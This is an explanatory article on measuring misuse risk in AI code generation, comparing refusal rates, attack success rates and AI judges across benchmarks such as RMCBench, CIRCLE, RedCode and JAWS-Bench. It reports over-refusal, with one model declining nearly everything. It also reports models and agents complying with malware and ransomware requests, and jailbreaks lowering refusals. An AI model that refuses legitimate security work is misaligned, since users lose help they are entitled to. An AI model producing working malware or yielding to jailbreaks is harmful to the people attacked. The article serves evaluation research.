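# Refusal rates and functional harm as measures of misuse risk in AI code generation

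## From a harmful request to actual damage

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer code on request. Most people ask for something ordinary, such as a web page or a bug fix, but a few ask for malicious software, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Developers train their models to decline such requests. Evaluators check this training by sending a model a set of harmful requests and measuring its refusal rate, the share it declines. The compliance rate is the share it does not decline, whatever the quality of its output.

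*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology requests, reports that overall or domain-average refusal rates have so far been the main measure in companies' and academics' safety evaluations of the most advanced models. But a model that complies may produce a program that crashes, or one that anyone could have downloaded, so how well refusal rates measure danger depends on what happens after the model complies.

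A prompt corpus is a published set of test requests. The judge is whatever scores the responses, which may be a list of telltale phrases, a classifier, another AI model or a person. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-play. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as having produced harmful output. Evaluators differ on what counts, so two attack success rates may not measure the same thing.

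Over-refusal, the opposite failing, is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model will not help a hospital's security team take apart a virus found on its network. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance separately, because an overall refusal rate mixes the two. A model that declined everything would get a perfect refusal rate. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put it in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Kimi K2.6 behaved somewhat like this in the biology study. It had the highest refusal rate of the models tested and hardly distinguished between the more and the less dangerous requests.

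### What misuse risk is

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. Risk here combines the probability of a harm and its magnitude.

A refusal rate is the proportion of test requests that a model declines, and in its plain form each request counts the same. Declining to write a program that flips someone's screen upside down raises the rate as much as declining to write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms caused several of the costliest cyberattacks on record, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

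The guideline also covers only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what was there before. Attackers already have software tools, and some of those may serve them better than a language model would. The matching term for a single attacker is uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with the model than with the other means available. In a simple example from the institute, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time. The attacker can then fit 25% more attacks into the same period (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25), and if each attack does as much damage as before, the model adds a quarter of the existing damage. The institute doubts that the relationship is so linear in reality, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or attacks that take less time may draw in new attackers.

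### The steps in between

Take a request for ransomware. For the model to add to the damage in the world, six things have to hold:

1. The model complies.
2. The output is what the person asked for. A model can agree to help and then supply a teaching example, or a template with the harmful part missing.
3. The code parses, meaning that it follows the grammar of its programming language well enough for a computer to read it.
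4. The program runs without crashing.
5. It has its intended effect on a real target, which may have antivirus software, backups and staff who notice things.
6. The attacker could not easily have got the same program elsewhere.

A refusal rate measures only compliance, the first condition on the list. Functional harm, the extent to which an output would do the requested damage if someone used it, covers the next four. Availability elsewhere is a matter of uplift. It differs from the other conditions because the damage may happen even without the model's help, since ransomware copied from a public archive locks files just as well as ransomware written by the model.

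Coding systems can comply with many more harmful requests than they turn into working harmful code. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked in turn whether systems complied with a request and whether the resulting code was harmful, parsed and ran. The systems complied with 61% of requests made by prompt alone, and 27% of them ended in harmful code that ran to completion.

Comparing models by refusal rate can be misleading when they lose different fractions at each step. If the fractions were the same, the model with the lower refusal rate would still produce more working malware. But suppose two models each receive 100 requests for ransomware. One refuses 80 and writes 20 programs, of which 15 would work. The other refuses 40 and writes 60 programs, of which 3 would work. The first model refuses twice as often but produces five times as many working programs. These figures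 are invented, but refusal rates alone can't rule out that real models behave this way.

A low success rate can also still leave a serious risk, because attackers can try again. If a quarter of attempts yield a working program and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has about a 76% chance of getting at least one. How much retrying helps depends on the crime. The U.S. AI Safety Institute contrasts debugging an attack program on one's own machine, where an attacker can fail as often as they like, with using it on a closely monitored target, where a single failure may give them away.

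The refusal rate limits how many working programs a model can produce in a test. A model that declines 80 of 100 requests can produce at most 20. But this limit applies only to the requests as worded. The institute warns that models trained to decline a harmful request will often comply once somebody reframes it or adds text to it. Maple and colleagues measured this effect in eight models that anyone can download, using requests about violent crime, weapons, privacy and other hazards. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks, perhaps because they detected the jailbreak's form or failed to interpret the altered request.

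### Why code differs from text

An essay on how ransomware spreads causes damage only if someone reads it, judges whether it is right and then does the work. On this basis, Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, separate test requests for executable code, which they call "a ready-to-run weapon", from requests for security knowledge, which they describe as information that a human attacker must still apply. They object to corpora that mix the two, because a single refusal rate cannot distinguish a model that writes malware but will not discuss it from one that discusses it but will not write it.

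Coding models seem to refuse requests for harmful information more often than matching requests for code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a companion review by Young and Moody (2026), cites their own unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all the information requests, but their refusal rates for the code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. With gaps as wide as the largest of these, a model's overall refusal rate could change a good deal depending on the mix of questions and programming tasks in the corpus.

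Code also allows tests that prose does not. Grading an essay requires an expert with a scoring guide, or an AI model standing in for one. With a program, an evaluator can check whether it parses and whether it finishes without crashing. If the task has a checkable outcome, the evaluator can also test whether the program achieved it, as software companies do with automated tests of their own products.

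A program can run perfectly and do nothing harmful, and one that works on an empty test machine may fail against a defended network. Researchers cannot responsibly attack a real hospital to find out. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists this among the field's basic difficulties, because imitating an attacker realistically may be too dangerous or unethical.

Agents are systems that let a model read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, a person must still copy, install and usually repair the code, whereas an agent can write the program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault in one session. Saha and colleagues point out that agents often hold elevated privileges on the machines where they work, so one under an attacker's direction could install a backdoor itself. Hosted code interpreters, services in which a model executes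 its own code on request, leave even fewer steps between complying with a request and running the code. CIRCLE, one of the thirteen corpora that Young and Moody reviewed, consists of 1,260 requests for such services to run code that exhausts processor time, memory or disk space. If the model complies, the service runs the code without the attacker having to copy or launch anything.

### Insecure code for honest users

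The term "code security" often covers a second problem as well. A user may ask in good faith for a login page, and the model writes one with a flaw that lets an intruder read the customer database. Refusing would have been the wrong response. The evaluator needs to know whether the code contains exploitable bugs, so they give the model ordinary programming tasks and audit the security of the results.

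Young and Moody distinguish vulnerability evaluation, which tests whether a model suggests insecure code to honest programmers, from refusal evaluation, where the requests are openly malicious and the judge records whether the model declined. They report that a substantial fraction of the benchmarks described as "code security" work measure the former, and that surveys of the field regularly conflate the two. They are easy to confuse because some test suites contain both. The first release of Meta's CyberSecEval measured how readily models suggest insecure code and, separately, how they respond to 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. Its headline finding, that more capable models suggest insecure code more readily, concerns the risk to honest programmers and doesn't show how the same models respond to malicious requests.

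The International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates misuse, where someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, from malfunction, according to ASIS International's summary. Training a model to refuse more malicious requests does not make the code it writes for a harmless request, such as a login page, more secure.

### Whether the number measures what people take it to measure

A bathroom scale gives consistent, accurate readings of weight, but weight is a poor measure of fitness. A rower and someone who has not exercised in years can weigh the same, so a more precise scale would not show which of them is fit.

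Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the psychological term "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to represent. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 published benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness".

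One can ask whether a refusal rate measures a model's tendency to refuse, and then whether that tendency is any guide to misuse risk.

Two AI models can get the same score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by refusing different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench and three other sets from HELM Safety, a public suite for comparing models. Nearly every model passed nearly every item on the other three sets, so those sets barely distinguish the models. On HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67%, and a single underlying tendency could not account for which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. The best statistical model with one scale predicted unseen results with an error of 0.322 (lower is better). A model with three scales, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, reduced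 the error to 0.258. Only 67 of the items concern cybercrime, so the result does not carry over directly to corpora made up entirely of coding requests, though those also vary in their mix of requests.

Bean and colleagues discuss content validity, which is whether a test represents all the important aspects of what it claims to measure. A refusal rate lacks content validity as a measure of misuse risk because it leaves out everything that happens after a model complies. It might still be a usable proxy. Weight gives some indication of fitness across a large population, and refusal rates might similarly track functional harm closely enough to rank models. Only studies that measure both can establish whether they do.

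### The practical case for counting refusals

The most obvious reason is that refusals are easier to measure than harm. A refusal test needs a list of requests, access to the model and a judge, and it can run automatically overnight. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated testing, lists refusal testing as an example of adversarial testing that evaluators can automate. The largest corpus in Young and Moody's review has 12,662 requests. Running the resulting programs would take isolated machines set up for each programming language. Measuring uplift takes participants, whom evaluators must recruit, supervise and compare with people working without the model.

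Refusal tests are also easy to repeat. An evaluator can send the same requests to this month's model and last month's, use the same judge, and compare the results. Maple and colleagues rely on this when they send each request both plainly and inside a jailbreak and score both the same way, so that they can attribute a difference in the results to the jailbreak. Comparing figures from different corpora is much less reliable, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as only beginning to emerge.

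Safety is another argument for measuring refusals, because evaluators can count them without executing any code. If a model complies, the logs may still contain malicious code that someone has to store carefully.

Finally, developers can change how a model handles harmful requests, whereas they have little control over the attacker's skill, the target's defences or the malware already on the internet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes refusal training among the measures a developer can take against misuse. Stewart and colleagues have doubts about the scores, but they regard refusal as a good candidate for a real, measurable trait because an identifiable training process produces it. If a model starts complying with requests that its predecessor declined, its developer can look for a specific fault and has a known way of working on it, whether or not any of the new code would have run.

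## How refusals are counted and why the counts disagree

A refusal rate depends on which requests an evaluator sends, which responses count as refusals, and which judge applies the rule, and evaluators of code-writing models have differed on all three. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that eleven models refused an average of 28.71% of requests for malicious code. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven newer models, and none refused more than 7.1% of requests. The tests differed too much for this gap to show that models had become more compliant. Chen and colleagues asked for viruses, spyware and the like, whereas Chua asked hosted code interpreters to use up processor time, memory or disk space. The two tests also sorted the responses differently.

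### The requests

Young and Moody compared thirteen public corpora of requests for malicious code, released between 2023 and 2025. The smallest has 100 requests. The largest, CySecBench, has 12,662, which AI models generated from a list of 657 malicious terms. AdvBench, an early and widely reused set, has 520 short requests that range from malware to fraud, weapons and disinformation. Another corpus has 406 requests, most of them drawn from malicious programs found on GitHub. Young and Moody point out that an 80% refusal rate on CySecBench does not necessarily measure the same behavior as an 80% refusal rate on MalwareBench, where most requests are wrapped in jailbreaks.

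The number of requests in a corpus is a poor guide to how much it tests. Chua's CIRCLE has 1,260 requests, but 1,200 of them pair each of 60 tasks with 20 different introductions, so a model that mishandles one task can fail 20 times.

The corpora also cover some kinds of malware more than others. Young and Moody merged the corpora's own categories into a list of 22. Trojans, spyware, ransomware and phishing each appear in at least seven corpora. Only two corpora cover attacks that tamper with the software components other programs rely on, and only one has a category, with roughly 50 requests, for attacks on firmware, the software built into devices. A high refusal rate on these corpora is therefore mostly evidence about well-known kinds of malware.

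Ten of the thirteen benchmarks consist only of single requests, and scoring each request separately can miss a harmful aim spread over several. Two others, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, test the model as an agent, so the evaluator has to judge a whole session. An agent might create two files and decline to write the next. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the evaluator's rule, which hardly matters when there is only one response to score.

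Unlike a typical refusal test, Scam2Prompt checks whether the model's code contains the web address of a known scam. Its 1,559 requests read like ordinary programming questions and never mention anything malicious. An honest developer could have sent any of them, and the best response is working code without the scam address.

Even within one corpus, the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of requests. Chen and colleagues based RMCBench's 473 requests on malicious programs they had collected from GitHub. In 282 of the requests, the model has to write a program from a description in words. In the other 191, it has to fill a gap in existing malicious code or translate the code into another programming language. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that started from a description and 11.52% of those that started from code. The overall rate of 28.71% is the average of the two, weighted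 by the number of requests of each kind. With equal numbers, the same behaviour would have produced about 26%.

Part of this gap may exist because some requests required little code. The missing code in the gap-filling tasks averaged 3.8 lines. Chen and colleagues counted filling it in as harmful even if those lines were harmless by themselves, because they completed a malicious program. But request size can't explain the whole gap, because the models refused even fewer of the translation requests (7.29%, against 15.36% for gap-filling), which required an entire program.

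Refusal rates also depended on wording. The models refused 60.80% of the descriptions that contained an openly malicious word, such as "virus", and 28.43% of those that contained none. Oddly, jailbreaks raised the average for descriptions without such words to 36.18%. Most of the jailbreaks were written for ChatGPT, and they lowered ChatGPT-3.5's refusal rate from 22.55% to 4.00% but raised Llama 3 8B's from 28.43% to 69.00%.

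The choice of requests can also change which model looks safest. MPT-7B had the highest refusal rate of the eleven models when the request started from code (33.51%), but only the seventh highest when it started from a description (44.33%). All eleven models are long out of date, but the mix of requests would affect the overall refusal rates of newer models in the same way if they too refuse some kinds of request more than others.

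### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Young and Moody built their prompt bank to separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, and found that existing corpora often mixed the two. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, 390 were for text and only 130 were for a program. From CySecBench, they first kept only requests phrased as orders to write or build something, but 1,125 of the remaining 1,820 were still for text.

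Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for knowledge and 40% of requests for code. It would refuse 77.5% of requests on a corpus with AdvBench's proportions, but only 40% on RMCBench, where every request is for code. A second model that refuses 77.5% of both kinds would tie with the first on AdvBench, although the first complies with 60% of requests for malicious code and the second with 22.5%.

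Young and Moody used five AI models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, to label 3,133 requests from four corpora. Every model received the same instructions, with eight worked examples, and labeled each request "code" or "knowledge". The label depended on the form of the expected output, so a request to "develop" a plan for stealing data was a request for knowledge, because a plan is not a program. Each request received the label that at least three of the five models gave it. After final cleaning, the bank held 1,554 requests for code and a comparison set of 388 requests for knowledge.

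All five models gave the same label to 69.3% of the requests. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because judges who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two judges and Fleiss' kappa is for more than two. By a common convention, values from .61 to .80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". Young and Moody's five models had a Fleiss' kappa of .876 on the 2,488 requests for which all five returned a usable label.

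Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly everything belongs in one category. In *Code as a Weapon*, the successor to their first prompt bank, Young and Moody (2026) had a new set of five models label eight corpora. On RMCBench the average agreement between pairs of models was .975, yet kappa was −.012. Nearly every label was "code", so models that assigned that label without reading the requests would have agreed almost as often, and kappa counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Young and Moody therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa for such corpora, which seems sensible, since kappa alone would suggest that the models had been guessing.

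The successor bank covers 6,675 requests, with a lower kappa of .767. It was built mainly to check whether the labels depended on the choice of models. On the 3,133 requests in both banks, the old and new panels gave the same label 94.45% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was in both panels, although Young and Moody say that the panels had no model in common. The panels also used successive versions of the same Zhipu AI model. Even with this overlap, the agreement is good evidence that the distinction is fairly stable. It is weaker evidence that any single judge would be enough, because individual models in the new panel labelled from 60.6% to 73.7% of the requests as code. The model with the 73.7% figure also left 123 requests unlabelled, because the service hosting it blocked them because of their content.

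Neither panel had human labels to check against, so the models could share a mistake. More importantly for refusal rates, these kappas measure agreement on what is being requested, so they are no evidence that judges agree on whether a response is a refusal. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen corpora they reviewed came with a statistic for agreement between independent raters on its refusal labels.

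### The responses

A model may decline part of a request, offer a safer program instead, ask what the user has in mind, or return nonsense. Chen and colleagues classified responses as refused, harmful or unclear. They counted a response as refused if it declined the harmful part and then offered benign code. They counted blank, garbled or off-topic responses as unclear, along with code for a different, harmless task.

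In CIRCLE, Chua sorted results into six outcomes: the model refused, proposed a safer version of the task, asked a follow-up question, wrote code that failed to do the job, carried out the task, or ran past the time limit. Chua counted safer proposals separately from refusals, so a response that Chen and colleagues would have called a refusal might not be one in CIRCLE.

The definition of a refusal can change which model appears to refuse more often. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of Chua's requests and GPT-4.1 mini refused 1.6%. But GPT-4.1 mini also asked a follow-up question 37.1% of the time and proposed something safer 2.1% of the time. Counting all three responses, GPT-4.1 mini held back from the task as worded in 40.8% of cases, against 9.1% for o4-mini. It isn't obvious which figure is better, because a follow-up question may be a sensible precaution or may only delay a user who has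 an answer ready.

The extra categories also record outcomes that a refusal rate omits. Of the seven models, o4-mini refused most often, so it would rank as the safest on refusals alone, but it also carried out the most tasks, 70.2%. GPT-4.1 refused just 0.5% but carried out 43.7%, partly because 18.7% of its responses contained code that failed to do the task. Some of the other differences had little to do with the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the time limit on 65.1% of the requests, and Google's service stops any program after 30 seconds.

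Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, by labelling 269 of the responses themselves. GPT-4 identified all 60 responses that the researchers considered refusals, but wrongly counted five others as refusals. It did much worse with the 38 responses they considered unclear, calling 27 of them harmful. According to Chen and colleagues, some of these contained only a fragment of malicious code, usually meaningless and hard to read. Young and Moody overlook this check when they state in their review that no corpus has human labels for calibrating an AI judge.

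In that sample, GPT-4's refusal count was only slightly too high, at 65 instead of 60, but it counted 195 harmful responses where the researchers counted 171. An AI judge can therefore be quite reliable at identifying refusals and still overstate how much harmful code a model produced.

### The judge

The oldest method of counting refusals searches each response for phrases on a list. A response that contains a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. One widely copied list has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not". This method is a particular problem for code because Python uses "is not" to compare two values, so a complete piece of malware could count as a refusal.

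In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers choose their judges by reviewing 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model. The review excluded papers on the safety of generated code, so the counts describe red teaming of text responses.

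Wan and colleagues then had eight automated judges score the same responses. They used AdvBench's 520 requests with two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and two published attacks, one that altered the request and one that altered the model. Wan labelled the 1,040 responses to the altered requests by hand, and the table gives the results for those responses. "Missed" is the number of attacks that the human labels counted as successes but the judge scored as failures, and "added" is the number that the human labels counted as failures but the judge scored as successes.

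| Judge | Attack success, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 3 | Missed | Added | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | .65 |
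| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | .76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | .81 |

The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, although every judge scored the same 1,040 responses. All the judges agreed on 928 of them, nearly all clear failures. The differences came from the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that humans had labeled successful.

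Agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of .21 to one of .81. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, had the lowest kappa, although it matched the human label on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92%. A judge that called every attack a failure would match the human label 95% of the time, but it would detect no successful attacks and its kappa would be 0. The percentage of correct labels is therefore close to useless for assessing a judge when harmful responses are rare, as they should be with a well-trained model.

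The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). The human labels showed little difference between the models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's result was statistically significant, and it was largely an error. OpenAI Moderation classifies the response without the request. Of the Llama 3 responses it wrongly flagged, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, in which the model mentioned the weapon while declining to help.

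The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier and the human may have used different criteria for success in these cases.

The choice of cutoff alone can change the rate. One version of the GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published work does, gave 1.3%.

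The human labels don't measure functional harm either. For serious requests, including those for hacking and malware, Wan counted a response as a success if the model agreed and provided steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm. A judge that matched these labels perfectly would therefore still count broken malware as a successful attack. The labels also came from one person, and AdvBench is a general corpus, so the results don't establish how well any of these judges would do on a corpus of coding requests.

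### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that a given kind of attack achieves its goal against a given system. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. They use the analogy of a drug trial, where it would make no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.

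Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of jailbreak methods that used different numbers of responses per request. In one study, a jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but had used a single response for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier large comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

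Refusal rates have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues recorded one response per request, with settings that let the answer vary between runs. A model that declines a request nine times out of ten would usually be counted as refusing, but a user who kept trying would usually get the code. A refusal rate based on single responses therefore measures something different from one that requires the model to refuse every time.

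The choice of requests can also distort the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. When models answer requests like these, the attack success rate rises without anyone being in more danger. CIRCLE may have a milder form of this problem. To avoid doing real damage, Chua kept the requests within the limits that code interpreters normally impose. This was responsible, but it makes it less clear that a model should refuse them.

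Errors by the judge can create a difference where none exists. The rate that an evaluator should expect to report is

(share of successes the judge recognises × true success rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × true failure rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed exactly half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76% of the successes but mistakes 16% of the failures for successes. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The evaluator therefore needs to know both error rates for each system. Using the same judge, or checking that it is equally accurate on both systems, is not enough.

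OpenAI Moderation's treatment of Llama 3's refusals is a real example of this. CIRCLE could have a similar problem, because its judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the seven models tested, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour their own output. Chua did not report how often GPT-4.1 misjudged each model, so readers can't tell whether such a bias affected the results.

Their argument is persuasive about comparisons between studies, where the requests, the number of attempts and the judge usually all differ, but it may be a little too discouraging about large differences. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the attack on the model itself succeeded far more often than the one that altered the requests, according to all eight judges. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge, and no plausible judging error would have closed it. Such an error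 could close a gap of two or three points between models.

### Changes on a fixed test

Refusal counts are more reliable when an evaluator repeats a test on a new version of the same model, provided the settings, the number of attempts and the judge's cutoff also stay the same. The mix of requests may be arbitrary, but both versions are tested on the same mix.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody warn that three of their five judges are hosted by companies that may update them without notice. Even if the judge stays the same, the new version of the tested model may write differently from the old one. If it explains its refusals at greater length, for example, a judge that reacts to alarming words could count more of them as successful attacks. Evaluators can guard against this by hand-labelling a sample of responses from each version, as Chouldechova and colleagues' argument implies.

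Small changes in a refusal rate may still be noise. If a model refuses about 30% of RMCBench's 473 requests, and one treats those requests as a random sample of their kind, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way. Comparing the two versions request by request is more precise than comparing the totals. For a corpus like CIRCLE, which repeats each task with 20 different introductions, the margin is wider than it would be for the same number of unrelated requests.

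A fixed test can also show whether refusal training has worked, as long as the developer didn't train the model on the test. MOCHA, one of the corpora in Young and Moody's review, comes with a separate set of training requests. Its creators reported that training on these requests raised refusal rates by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test requests and by up to 32.4% on other corpora. The second figure is more informative because a model could have improved on the first by learning MOCHA's style.

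Refusal rates for each type of request can be more useful to a developer than the total. In RMCBench, Llama 3 8B refused 76.25% of the descriptions with openly malicious words and 28.43% of those without. The two groups contained different requests, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Even so, a developer would have good reason to suspect that the model was reacting more to particular words than to what the program would do, and could test the next version for this problem.

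## Running the code in an isolated machine

To find out whether malicious code works, an evaluator has to run it where it can do no damage. Evaluators usually run it in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs, which they can delete afterwards. Some use a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, including the operating system.

The evaluator starts with a fresh container and puts in whatever the program will need, such as dummy files to encrypt or a local server to contact. The model, or an agent built on it, then receives the request and writes its code to the container. A script, a person or another AI model runs the code and checks the result. If an agent has already run the code while working on the task, inspecting the container may be enough.

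The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. The easier criterion is that the program finishes without an error, which it reports by convention by returning an exit code of 0 to the operating system. The harder criterion is that the program carried out the request, such as by encrypting the dummy files. Testing this requires writing a separate check for each kind of damage.

### Checking for the effect

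*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the harder criterion to 4,050 requests for an agent to run risky code. The requests covered 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file or shutting down a process. Some contained the code and others described it in words. After the agent finished, a script run in the container checked for the effect. If the task was to delete a file, the script listed the folder's contents to check whether the file was gone. If the task was to read a file, it searched the agent's output for a word from the file.

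Each request ended in rejection, execution failure or attack success. A refusal rate combines the last two, so it can make an agent look more dangerous in a setting where its attacks succeed less often. When an agent built on GPT-3.5 received Python code to run, it rejected 19.07% of the requests, failed on 1.60% and achieved the harmful effect in 79.33%. When it received short summaries in words instead, rejections fell to 10.00%, but attack success also fell, to 69.07%, because failures rose to 20.93%.

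Some agents failed because they explained the code instead of running it, or wrongly reported that a working web address was invalid. Others tried to debug code that had no bugs and removed its harmful function in the process. Guo and colleagues had first run every piece of code without an agent and had repaired or dropped any that did not produce the intended effect, so they had good reason to attribute the failures to the agents.

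However, their scripts searched for refusal phrases such as "I apologize" before checking for the effect, so an agent that deleted the file and then apologised would wrongly count as having refused. Some scenarios also involved code that was merely buggy, such as weak password encryption. In those cases, "attack success" meant only that the faulty code had run; nothing in the container was damaged.

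In a second part of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues asked for 160 pieces of malware. They considered malware too open-ended to write a separate test for each program, so they used three general checks. GPT-4 judged whether the code was complete, a compiler tested whether it would run, and VirusTotal scanned it with many antivirus products to see if any flagged it. An agent built on Mistral-7B refused nothing and scored 75.3% for accuracy with the GPT-4 judge, but VirusTotal flagged only two of its programs (1.3%). An agent built on GPT-4 refused 11.3% of the requests and scored 66.9%, and VirusTotal flagged nine of its programs (5.6%). The Mistral agent therefore looked more dangerous than the GPT-4 agent by refusals and the judge's score, but less dangerous by virus scans.

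Guo and colleagues take the low VirusTotal figures as a sign that malware written by models is far less malicious than malware written by people. That may be right, but antivirus products work partly by recognising known malware, so a newly written program can go undetected and still do damage.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compares generated scripts with real malware by how often they trigger Sigma rules when run. These rules are shared descriptions of suspicious activity in computer logs. This comparison seems closer to measuring functional harm than a virus scan of the file, although an attempt that goes on to fail can still trigger a rule.

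### The four rates in JAWS-Bench

JAWS-Bench, which Saha and colleagues introduced in *Breaking the Code*, uses the easier criterion but records how far each request gets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the agent complied and then whether the resulting files are harmful. Standard parsers check the harmful files for syntax errors. Finally, a second agent, which may run the files but not edit them, tries to build and run the program in a container. The program passes if it runs to completion with exit code 0.

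The four published rates are:

Compliance rate = |C| ÷ |S|

Attack success rate = |C ∩ H| ÷ |S|

Syntax-error-free rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P| ÷ |S|

Runtime-error-free rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P ∩ R| ÷ |S|

S is the set of all requests. C contains the requests that the agent complied with, H those that produced harmful files, P those whose files parsed, and R those whose program ran to completion. The bars give the number of requests in a set, and ∩ means the requests that are in both sets. All four rates have the same denominator, so the difference between one rate and the next is the share of requests lost at that step. The fourth is the runnable rate.

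Saha and colleagues used three kinds of workspace, the folder in which the agent works. The first was empty, and the agent had to write a program from one of 182 descriptions from RMCBench. The second held one malicious file with a gap to fill, and there were 100 such files. The third held a malicious project of several files with one function missing, and there were 180 such projects.

| Workspace | Models averaged | Complied | Harmful | Parsed | Ran |
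|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 7 | 60.52% | 57.75% | 52.30% | 27.21% |
| Single file | 6 | 77.67% | 71.17% | 26.00% | 4.33% |
| Several files | 6 | 83.96% | 74.06% | 59.85% | 31.27% |

The empty-workspace averages include Llama 3 8B, a small model missing from the other two rows. For the six models in all three rows, compliance in the empty workspace averaged 56.19% and the runnable rate averaged 28.11%. For these models, compliance rose by about 28 percentage points between the empty workspace and the multi-file one, while the runnable rate rose by only 3.

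The most striking results came from the single-file workspace, where agents complied with over three-quarters of the requests, but fewer than one request in twenty ended in harmful code that ran. This workspace produced far less working malware than the empty workspace, even though its compliance rate was higher.

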